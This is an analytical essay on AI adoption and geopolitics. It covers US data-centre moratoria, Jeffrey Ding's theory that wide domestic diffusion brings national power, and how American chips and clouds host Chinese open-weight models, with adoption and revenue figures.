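Some local governments restricted data centres before they had a specific proposal to consider. Officials in Independence County, Arkansas, were worried about their water supply and banned data centres through 2031 before receiving a specific proposal, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Boise, Idaho, suspended what its mayor calls "mega data centers" in November, when it had no applications for them.

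Voters were just as hostile. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a count by the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, which found that Americans had voted on 47 local measures about data centres that year by 4 November, and that 46 of the results favoured tighter control. The places that held votes were probably more hostile than average, but a result this lopsided is still striking. However, Data Center Watch found little evidence that the issue consistently decides who wins elections.

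State governments have been more hesitant. On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium on large data centres. ECOS's *New York Governor Issues First Statewide Moratorium on Large-Scale Data Centers* reports that it suspends environmental permits for new data centres that would use at least 50 megawatts, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that it will last up to a year. Maine nearly acted first, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed a moratorium in April because it made no exception for a project at a former mill, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026).

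In August, Texas stopped approving data centre connections to the state's power grid until officials had audited the projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Policy watchers questioned how much the audits would curb growth, and industry leaders praised the audits (Cobler, 2026, *Data center audit lacks specifics*).

### Do local refusals slow AI down?

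Few of the local measures against data centres restrict the use of AI. A resident of Boise who votes against a data centre can still use a chatbot that runs on servers in another state. Opponents mostly complain about electricity, water and noise, and a company that solved those problems might win many of them over.

Data centre construction has also continued. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports record building in the United States in the first half of 2026, with capacity in the main markets reaching 10.9 gigawatts and only 1.4 percent of it vacant. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals worldwide in the same six months for data centres of more than 100 megawatts, a number it described as still at historic levels.

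Refusing data centres reduces the total amount of AI only when sites and electricity run short before chips do. Kaltheuner notes that chipmakers are already working near their limits. If one American county refuses a data centre, its chips will therefore go to another county or country, and the world will have as much AI as before.

There are signs that this has begun. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* cites an estimate from the research firm Sightline Climate that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity due in 2026 might arrive late. But Sightline attributed the potential delays to power shortages and permit problems as well as organised opposition, and its estimate dates from February, before most of the moratoria.

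Developers are now suing to overturn refusals, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026). The Berkman Klein Center's *State Data Center Policy* (2026) identifies a trend towards state laws that override local preferences. The federal government has less power here. Trump signed a law on 3 December to speed up federal infrastructure permits, but Hunter points out that data centres typically do not need them.

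### Schools, polls and unwelcome models

School boards have restricted the use of AI itself. Education Week reported that the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans in September 2026 on student use of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Both of these large institutions chose to restrict a technology that its makers were eager to supply. But the bans are easy to evade, since a child who cannot use a chatbot in class can use one on a phone that evening. The districts can decide how teachers teach and what pupils do in the classroom, but they have much less say over whether children use AI at all.

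Opinion polls show a similar gap between people's views of AI and their willingness to use it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Yet nearly three quarters were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday activities. Polls like this suggest that politicians could win support for restrictions, but they are poor evidence that people will give up AI voluntarily.

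Governments and companies have also rejected particular models. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, until OpenAI changed how it handled users' data. In January 2025 the authority also moved against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which Australia banned from government devices a few days later. At the Senate hearing where Brad Smith argued for spreading American AI, he said Microsoft did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app. Microsoft nevertheless offered DeepSeek's open-weight model to its cloud customers.

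Each refusal concerned one supplier or one way of handling data, and users could turn to other models. Buyers can therefore bargain over the terms on which they adopt AI, and Italy got changes within weeks. Keeping AI out altogether would be much harder, because a government would have to refuse every supplier and stop its citizens from downloading open-weight models.

### What remains of inevitability

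The prediction that people around the world will use AI widely holds despite these objections. More than a billion people already use it, nobody can recall published model weights, and the refusals of 2026 left almost all of those people free to continue. Governments have phased out very widely used products, including leaded petrol, but drivers could switch to unleaded, while the only comparable substitute for AI is other AI.

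The pace of AI is not inevitable, because permits, power supplies, chip exports and the rules of schools and hospitals affect it, and people control most of these. So far they have not slowed AI much worldwide, judging by the record construction in the same months as the moratoria. A country that wanted to slow adoption within its borders could do far more than a county can, though it might be at a disadvantage if its rivals did not do the same.

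The form AI takes is also partly a choice. Legislatures can reserve some jobs for humans, and a large buyer can insist on a model it can inspect or replace. Narayanan and Kapoor are most persuasive here, because these decisions come in the later stages, after the model exists.

It is harder to say whether someone is bound to build the most advanced systems. Borretti is right that a few governments could make this very difficult, and the nuclear precedent shows that determined governments can restrain even a technology that many countries want. But none of the historical cases involved rival great powers jointly giving up a technology that neither yet had and both considered decisive. Without an agreement between the United States and China, I expect someone to keep building, so any firm prediction depends on predicting the two countries' politics.

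## Does wide adoption at home make a country more powerful?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks a country's economic power depends more on how widely its own industries use a technology than on which country invented it. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) sets out the theory, and it has drawn attention from Microsoft and the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). The book is about the size and productivity of economies. Ding and Allan Dafoe make a separate argument about armies.

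### How adoption could shift power

In The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding says no country will have the only frontier firms in a general-purpose technology such as electricity or AI. Rivals soon get their own versions, so he argues that the country that gains most is the one that uses the technology in the largest part of its economy. Small gains in many industries add up to faster growth, and a country that sustains that growth for decades can overtake one that was ahead.

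Businesses have to reorganise their work to gain much from a new technology. When factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric motors, they kept the shafts and belts that carried power from one central engine to every machine, and they gained little. The large gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Ding expects AI to require similar reorganisation and to take several decades to have a significant effect on the economy.

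The older explanation of how technology makes countries powerful is the leading-sector account. In this view, a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries and earning exceptional profits while its lead lasts. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow’s Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, presents Ding's book as a critique of this account. The two differ on almost everything a government would want to know:

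| | Leading-sector account | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Source of power | Dominating innovation in a few industries | Using a general-purpose technology in most industries |
| When the advantage appears | Early, while rivals cannot match the new industry | Decades later, after industries have reorganised |
| People who matter most | Star scientists and inventors | Ordinary engineers |
| Main danger | Leaks to rivals | Slow adoption at home |

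China leads in electric vehicles, but Jeffrey Ding says in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that the excitement about these cars falls into the leading-sector "trap". Electric vehicles may transform transport, but they do little for other industries. They don't improve AI, for example, whereas AI can improve how companies design and charge them.

### Why ordinary engineers matter

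A company that wants to use a new technology needs people who can adapt it to the company's work. Ding therefore argues that education and training should spread engineering skills widely instead of concentrating on a few brilliant researchers. Engineering courses turn scattered know-how into standard methods, which makes it easier for a firm with no experts to start using the technology. Engineers also tell customers what the technology can do and tell its makers what customers need.

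Ding prefers decentralised universities because each can adapt its courses to local employers. He contrasts the American system with China's attempt to introduce an AI major across its universities.

AI may not need engineers in the way earlier technologies did. Cardiff Garcia, who interviewed Ding for The New Bazaar, asked whether creativity or other skills might matter more. Ding accepted that they might, and that adopting AI agents could depend largely on communicating well with them. If agents can also do much of the engineering, a shortage of engineers will hold a country back less than it once did, though someone will still have to reorganise the work.

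### Better models or wider use?

Suppose two countries have economies of the same size. The first has better AI models, which raise output by 30 percent wherever people adopt them, but it uses them in only a fifth of its economy. The second has weaker models, which raise output by 25 percent, but it uses them in two fifths of its economy.

| | Gain where AI is in use | Share of economy using AI | Gain to the whole economy |
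|---|---|---|---|
| Better models, narrow use | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Weaker models, wide use | 25% | 40% | 10% |

The second country ends up with an economy almost 4 percent larger. If the change takes ten years, annual growth differs by a little under 0.4 percentage points, which few voters would notice in any one year.

The first country could catch up by spreading its models to a third of its economy. If only a fifth of the economy used them, they would have to raise output in that fifth by 50 percent, so wider use is the easier route as long as the best models are only somewhat better than the rest. But if AI began to speed up AI research and the gain in that fifth rose to 60 percent, the first country's total output would be 12 percent higher, and it would overtake the second without wider use. Ding doubts that such a feedback loop would remove the need for slow organisational change.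 Someone who expects that it would has good reason to care more about the frontier than Ding does.

### Three industrial revolutions

Ding's main evidence is historical. In the First Industrial Revolution, Britain became the leading economy although France was also producing many of the major breakthroughs. Ding found that Britain's advantage lay in the average technical literacy of people who worked with machines. Mechanics' institutes gave evening lectures, and associations connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs, so mechanised production could spread through many trades, not just cotton. The timing also fits this explanation, since economic historians have estimated that steam power, Britain's most famous invention of the period, added little to its productivity growth before about 1830. But Britain also had cheap coal, high wages and a large overseas trade, and one case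 is not enough to separate their effects from the effect of skills.

Between 1870 and 1913 Germany led the world in chemistry. It made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and American universities sent their best chemistry students there for doctorates. Yet the United States replaced Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes the American rise to machine tools, which let manufacturers produce interchangeable parts, and to a large supply of mechanical engineers who could introduce these methods across industries. This history is strong evidence that a country can dominate a leading sector without becoming the leading economy. It is weaker evidence for Ding's explanation of the American rise, because the United States also had more land, more natural resources and a larger home market than Germany.

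Japan is the best test, because the two accounts predicted opposite results. In the 1980s its companies dominated consumer electronics and much of the semiconductor industry, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. By one measure Ding uses, Japan's productivity had risen from around 30 percent of the American level to within 5 percent of it. Then its growth stalled. Ding found that Japan's total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, kept pace with America's in industries that produced information technology but fell far behind in industries that used it intensively. Japan's education ministry had tried to control the teaching of software engineering centrally, while American universities set their own courses.

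Japan's property and stock market crash in the early 1990s would explain a general slump better than it explains why computer producers kept up while businesses that used computers did not. The crash may still explain part of that gap, because many of the users were service businesses that sold only to cash-strapped Japanese customers.

### The statistical test

Ding also looked beyond the great powers. He compared many countries and found that those with broader training in software engineering had generally computerised more thoroughly.

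The result supports the theory's link between training and adoption but does not test the link between adoption and national power, for which Ding relies on the historical cases. The correlation could also have other explanations. For example, a competent government might improve both universities and the telephone network, without either improvement causing the other.

### What scholars object to

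*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects four reviews of Ding's book and his reply. Daniel Drezner, a scholar of international politics, finds the history persuasive but doubts that policymakers can use it, because a general-purpose technology is easiest to recognise after it has changed the economy. Two decades ago, nanotechnology looked like a good candidate. Ding answers that researchers can get an early indication from patents. He told The New Bazaar that patents citing machine learning come from a much wider range of fields than patents citing biotechnology.

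Drezner also points out that if the effects take decades, no politician has much incentive to prepare for them. Ding adds that the benefits of wide adoption go to many scattered users, while the benefits of supporting a leading sector go to a few companies. This helps explain why policymakers in Washington hear more from chipmakers than from the hospitals and small manufacturers that might use AI.

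Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want to know in advance what good training looks like. In Ding's cases it was evening lectures in one century and computer science degrees in another. If the only proof that a country trained its engineers well is that its industries adopted the technology, no evidence could disprove the theory. Ding concedes that he does not specify the right institutions, though he says their function has stayed the same. The statistical test helps because it measures training separately from computerisation, but nobody yet knows which kind of training to measure for AI.

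The historian Victor Seow asks who decides whether a technology has spread successfully. Governments like to report high numbers, and systems that impress officials in the capital may work badly where people use them. That warning applies to almost every figure on AI adoption.

David Kang objects that Japan, with far fewer people than the United States, had little chance of matching American total output, whereas China has four times America's population and can match it with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China has further to go than Japan had. He puts Japan's peak at about 85 percent of American output per person and 71 percent of total output, and China's total output today at around 65 percent of America's.

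These figures do not fit together. Japan had about half of America's population, so at 85 percent of America's output per person, its total output would have been about 43 percent of America's, not 71 percent. The 71 percent makes sense at the market exchange rates of the mid-1990s, when the yen was very strong, and the 85 percent makes sense after adjusting for the cost of living. With that adjustment applied to every figure, China's economy is now about 1.3 times the size of America's, with about a third of the output per person. Ding recommends a measure by the political scientist Michael Beckley that multiplies total output by output per person. With the United States at 1, Japan scored roughly 0.37 at its peak, and China scores roughly 0.43 today.

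By that measure, China is at least as serious a rival as Japan was, and Kang is right that adoption only partly explains a country's power. A very populous country can become powerful even if its average company uses technology badly. Ding's theory is better at explaining output per person, including why Japan stopped gaining on the United States.

### How many people use AI?

The most widely quoted comparison of AI use across countries is Microsoft's estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) explains that the company takes anonymised data from its own software and adjusts it for other devices, internet access and population. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) reports that the latest edition appeared on 21 September 2026 and covers 147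 economies.

凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports that 18.8 percent of working-age people worldwide and 33.0 percent in the United States used AI in the second quarter of 2026, with the United States still in 21st place. The UAE ranked first at 73.3 percent and Singapore second at 64.3 percent, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). South Korea made the largest gain, from 37.1 to 40.6 percent in three months. Microsoft had earlier linked the growth in Asia partly to models that work better in Asian languages.

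Most of the countries ahead of the United States in AI adoption rely heavily on models that Americans developed. This fits Ding's distinction between inventing a technology and using it. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) concludes from America's low rank that leadership in innovation does not by itself bring wide adoption. Use also varies widely within the country, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*.

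The ranking is still a poor measure of what Ding has in mind. It counts someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe in three months the same as a programmer who uses AI all day. A high rank also does not make a small country a great power, since even a very productive UAE would have a small economy. Microsoft, which sells AI, has an interest in governments treating adoption as a goal.

### American companies and American productivity

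Surveys of companies come closer to measuring what the theory describes, but their results depend heavily on the question. The Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In autumn 2025, about 10 percent said they had used it to produce goods or services. When the bureau broadened the question late that year to cover any business function, the figure rose to about 17 percent, mostly because of the new wording. Spending data from the payments company Ramp showed that about 45 percent of its customers paid for AI products that autumn. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey the same year, 88 percent of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function.

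These figures measure different things. Ramp's customers include many young technology companies, and McKinsey's respondents tend to work for large organisations. The Census Bureau's sample represents American business as a whole, but its headline rate counts a two-person shop the same as a national retailer. None of the four figures measures how much of a company's work AI does, which the worked example above depends on.

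The clearest change so far is in software. Microsoft reports that programmers around the world uploaded changes to the code-hosting site GitHub 78 percent more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Uploads measure activity rather than the value of the code, and an AI agent can make many small changes that add little. Software is also the industry closest to AI. If the gains stopped there, the United States would resemble Japan in the 1990s, which was excellent at producing a technology but disappointing at using it.

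Output per hour of work in American businesses outside farming grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, and recently it has grown by a little more than 2 percent a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The increase is about what the first country in the example would see if its 6 percent gain were spread over ten years. But AI may not be the cause, since productivity also rose quickly in the late 1990s and early 2000s without generative AI, and companies can raise it in other ways, such as buying better machinery. Because Ding's theory predicts small effects at this stage, a modest figure does not refute it, and the theory will be hard to test before the 2030s.

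### China's "AI Plus" plan

In August 2025 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan called "AI Plus" to bring AI into scientific research, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The plan's targets are for the use of AI devices, agents and similar applications to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and for China to have a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. This is a policy for wide adoption at home, so it no longer makes sense to say that Chinese leaders care only about leading sectors.

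The plan gives no formula for the 70 percent, which makes progress hard to judge. If every new phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could reach the target without any factory changing how it works. The closest official figures come from surveys by the China Internet Network Information Center, a government body. It counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025 and 602 million that December, or about 37 and 43 percent of the population.

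Microsoft's estimate is much lower. According to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), the company put use at 15.4 percent of working-age people in China and 26.3 percent in the United States in the first half of 2025. Much of the gap between Microsoft's estimate and the Chinese survey probably comes from the method. Microsoft relies partly on data from Windows computers, and many Chinese people use domestic apps on their phones. The company adjusts for devices it cannot observe, but its estimate for China depends heavily on that adjustment. The Chinese survey includes phone users, though it relies on what people report and comes from a government with targets to meet. Its figures make it hard to argue that ordinary Chinese people are slow to try AI, but they don't measure use by companies.

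In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), Ding took the indicators in a 2020 international innovation index and separated those that reflect a country's ability to invent from those that reflect its ability to spread technology. China's average rank was about 14th in the world for invention and about 47th for spreading technology. This gap, which he calls a diffusion deficit, suggests that people who judge China by its patents and scientific papers will overestimate its power. But the data predate ChatGPT and the AI Plus plan, and they cover technology in general, so they are weak evidence about AI in 2026.

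In his October 2025 reply to reviewers, Ding still considered the United States "well positioned to win" the race to spread AI through its economy. He told China Leadership Monitor that central direction works for projects such as high-speed rail but much less well for general-purpose technologies, because small and medium-sized businesses adopt those in response to market incentives. He also thinks Washington worries too much about leaks and would do better to promote adoption at home and keep admitting Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

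Ding's criticism of chip controls is less convincing than the rest of his argument. He sees the controls as an attempt to monopolise innovation, but a country needs chips to run models as well as to train them. If Chinese companies cannot get enough compute to serve hospitals and factories, the controls also slow adoption in China, which by Ding's theory should matter more than slowing its next frontier model.

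### What follows for exports and inevitability

Brad Smith argued in his testimony for Microsoft for both wide adoption at home and exports, but Ding's evidence is only about adoption at home. In his cases, Britain, the United States and Japan rose or stalled depending on how their own industries used a technology. None of the cases shows that a country gained power because foreigners used its products. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan are closer to the leading-sector account, because they measure success by America's share of the world market and so judge the country by one industry's sales.

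In the earlier example, suppose each economy produces 100 before AI and the first country sells its better models to the second. The second country then gains 30 percent instead of 25 in two fifths of its economy, so its total gain rises from 10 to 12 before it pays for the models. If the price is 2, the seller captures the whole improvement. Its total gain rises from 6 to 8 while the buyer's stays at 10, so the gap between them narrows from 4 to 2. If the price is only 0.5, the gap widens to 5. With these numbers, the sale improves the seller's relative position only when the price is above 1, which is half of the 2 that the buyer gains by switching.

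This matters when the buyer is a rival. If the United States sells to Japan or Kenya, it can welcome the customer's gains and keep the revenue. A sale might also bring influence by making the buyer dependent, and Wei and Solingen think Ding pays too little attention to this. An argument for exports therefore has to rest on revenue, lock-in or influence, with separate evidence for each.

The theory also counts against the broader claims of inevitability. If technologies spread through economies on their own, rich countries with access to the same inventions would adopt them at about the same pace. The countries in Ding's cases did not, and he traces the differences to schools, universities and companies, which people can reform. This does not mean that a country can avoid AI forever. Japan's service industries eventually adopted computers, although in 2024 the government was still abolishing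 rules that required floppy disks.

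## Whose AI is spreading: American chips and Chinese models

The case for exporting AI rests on the assumption that the AI spreading abroad is American. In late 2026 that is true of chips, mostly true of cloud services and much less true of models. American developers still collect most of what customers pay for models, but Chinese models lead among those anyone can download, and many run in American data centres.

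### Chips and clouds

Georgetown University researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Hanna Dohmen and Sam Bresnick report in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026) that four American companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres. By David Sacks's test of 80 percent of global compute, the United States is already winning. But this share measures who designed the chips, and their owners anywhere in the world can run any model on them.

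Amazon, Microsoft and Google together receive more than half of all spending on cloud services. That spending includes hosting a shop's website and storing a bank's records, as well as AI.

Chinese developers also depend on American chips. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, found no public sign of which training chips developers had used for more than 40 percent of the models it checked. Among developers that disclose their chips, Nvidia dominates in both the United States and China, though Chinese developers increasingly add Huawei's Ascend chips (Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*).

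In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue looked in models' published weights for evidence of the chips used to make them. The weights retain traces of the starting values a model had before training. DePue recovered these traces and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not export to China. Earlier models from the same four companies matched an older Nvidia generation. The method identifies only the chips that created the starting values, and DePue thinks the same chips probably did the training but does not claim to have proved it.

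### Four ways to count the use of models

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, followed about 1,500 of the main open-weight language models. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Two other measures put China further ahead:

| Measure | Chinese share | What it counts | Main weakness |
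|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | Every request for a model's files | Automated software repeats requests, while a large company may download a model once |
| New derivatives, February 2026 | 70% | Adapted versions that people publish | Omits versions that companies keep private |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 73% | Text that the models process | Covers one marketplace, and only its ten most-used open models each month |

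All three shares cover only open models, which excludes closed models such as GPT and Claude, so they do not show that China supplies most of the world's AI.

Very small models also account for most downloads. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, puts models with under a billion parameters at 83 percent of downloads where the size is known, and models with more than 100 billion, which do the most demanding work, at 1 percent. Alibaba's Qwen family leads partly because it includes so many small models. In February 2026, six small Qwen 3 models had about as many downloads as everything from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined.

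The totals vary by source. Hugging Face (2026) puts the Chinese share of a year's downloads at 41 percent, still ahead of the United States, but it counts models of every kind, including many whose makers have no clear home country. In August 2026 Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months and over 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face's own count that summer, which Constellation Research quotes, was lower, at 151,448 derivatives for Alibaba's Qwen, but still well ahead of Google's 82,506. Alibaba's figures may include other download sites.

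Paid use is harder to observe. According to 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, the six most popular models on OpenRouter in July 2026, open or closed, all came from Chinese developers, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh. But OpenRouter attracts developers who want to compare models and prices, and its figures omit direct purchases from OpenAI or Anthropic. At Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June, while the expensive work still went to closed models.

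Shares of revenue differ from shares of usage because prices are so far apart. 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) gives list prices per million output tokens of $4.40 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If Chinese models at the lower price produced 70 percent of all tokens and American models at the higher price produced the rest, American developers would still collect 83 percent of the revenue.

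Published company accounts show the same pattern. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, took in about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025. The gap was enormous, though these figures are a year old and Chinese developers have grown since. MiniMax also relies unusually heavily on foreign customers. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, puts international sales at roughly 70 percent of its revenue.

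### Who earns what when Kimi runs on an American cloud

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, other companies can run the model and charge for access. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick found at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offering DeepSeek's latest model. American companies that specialize in running models, such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks, offer other Chinese models, and Nvidia publishes tools that help customers run them on its chips. Inside China, Chinese models increasingly run on Chinese chips, but Huawei has no chips to spare for users abroad.

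The model's licence determines how the money is divided. DeepSeek has released its main models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone sell access without paying DeepSeek. Moonshot's stricter licence for its Kimi K3 model requires any company that serves the model and has more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms. Microsoft's cloud customers have been able to use K3 through Fireworks since July 2026 (TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026)). By August, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of what they earned from the model, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). The talks were at an early stage and might not lead to a deal.

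If a customer spends $100, the division would be roughly this:

| Where the customer uses the model | Chinese developer | American cloud company and its suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek on an American cloud | $0 | $100 |
| Kimi K3 on an American cloud, on the terms Moonshot wants | $30 | $70 |
| Either model on its developer's own service | $100 | $0, unless the developer rents American compute |

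American companies therefore earn most of the money when they host a Chinese model. Whether they are better off depends on what the customer would have bought otherwise. Suppose an American cloud sells a Chinese model for $4.40 per million tokens and pays its developer nothing. A customer who would have bought no American model adds $4.40 to American revenue, but one who would have bought Claude Fable 5 at $50 reduces it by $45.60. American revenue rises only if fewer than about 9 percent of the Chinese model's users would otherwise have paid for Fable.

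Many of them would have chosen something cheaper. If the alternative is Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model, which costs $5, American revenue rises as long as fewer than 88 percent of users would have bought it. A 30 percent payment to the Chinese developer would lower the two thresholds to 6 and 62 percent. The calculation treats revenue as profit and assumes that customers use the same number of tokens at any price, but it shows why an American cloud company and an American model developer can see the same Chinese model differently.

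Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick conclude that American success in infrastructure is undermining the government's aim of dominating in models. The November 2026 rule on remote access doesn't stop American companies from hosting Chinese models, because it restricts renting compute to Chinese companies, and an American host that has downloaded DeepSeek's weights rents nothing to DeepSeek. Washington could forbid American companies to host Chinese models. Chinese developers would struggle to replace that capacity while chips are short, but hosts in other countries could take over some of the customers, and users with their own chips would keep running the models.

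### American applications with Chinese models inside

Application figures are the least satisfactory because they mostly count people who have tried an app. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in 140 markets in the weeks after its release in early 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), but someone who installs an app may open it only once.

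An American application can also contain a Chinese model. In November 2026 John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into this practice. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they also examined whether American companies must choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

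IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports what Airbnb and DoorDash told lawmakers about their use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that cost it at least $5,000 each to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so Chinese developers' revenue figures would not include any of this use.

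Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. Anysphere and Airbnb both had ordinary business reasons for using Chinese models. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* quotes Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, calling Alibaba's Qwen "fast and cheap."

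In the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which Congress spent $5 billion to remove from American networks, and warn that the models could become just as hard to replace. DoorDash's evidence does not support this warning well. The company estimated it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could abandon most of its other uses almost immediately.

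The chairmen make a stronger case when they say that Chinese models are hard to detect. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product, as Anysphere did, whereas a radio on a tower has a maker's label. Their proposed "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, would address this directly. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they made 12 recommendations in all, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and an American open-weight initiative.

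Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is in American business, and the chairmen acknowledge that much of it is hard to track. Hugging Face's data on large open models give another indication. Using that data, Tencent Tech (腾讯科技) reported that most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters that appeared in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted or converted from Chinese ones. The exceptions included Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

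### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between closed and open models by how many months an open model takes to match a closed model's score. Hugging Face's autumn report puts it at two to five months, according to 凤凰网科技. Graylin estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models is two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14.

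The gap seems to be longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in October. The House chairmen say it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind. They cite a Zhipu model that, according to an American developer, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That is a lag of about five months, slightly shorter than Epoch AI's estimate.

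All these estimates compare released models. The leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the best open model is further behind the best model in existence than the estimates show. The gap could also widen if the US government managed to stop distillation.

A three-month lag matters little to a company that wants to summarise support calls, especially when an open model can do some jobs for about a tenth of the price. GLM-5.2 even beat Claude Fable 5 in one test at designing a web page from a single prompt. A bank defending itself against hackers has much more reason to pay for the best model.

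### Why a Ugandan developer changed models

Many African developers have turned from closed American models to open Chinese ones, which have no per-use fee. Jane Munga, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (2026) that these developers want what Chinese companies offer and would consider an American product that offered the same. She warns against reading their choice as a preference for China.

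Munga's best example is Sunflower, a Ugandan language model that works in several languages. Its developer built it on Alibaba's Qwen 3 but used Gemma, Google's open-weight family, for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less compute to run and can fit on a phone. The developer could also train them on speech, which is valuable where many people cannot read. Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have been involved in the decision.

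Sunflower is one project, and Qwen still has almost twice as many derivatives as Google's models. But the case is evidence that an American company can win back a developer who has already built on a Chinese model. Google could also lose that developer again if the next Qwen suits Ugandan phones better. Collecting examples of a language that few datasets cover is hard work, but a developer who has done it can reuse them to train another company's model.

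### Where lock-in is weak and where it is strong

Arthur's account of lock-in fits AI models poorly if developers can switch between them easily, and many can. Graylin points out that the most popular model among Cursor's users changed nearly every month in 2025. Services such as OpenRouter make switching easier by offering many developers' models in one place, and some companies now send each request to the cheapest model that can handle it.

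In *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, Muhaj and Kennedy (2026) expect switching to become harder once companies and governments have built models into their systems. DoorDash's six-month estimate suggests that this happens. Six months is a long time, but it is much less than the years American carriers needed to replace Huawei's equipment, and the estimate covered only one use among many. A government that has tested and approved a model for its courts or hospitals might take longer, because it would have to start the approvals again.

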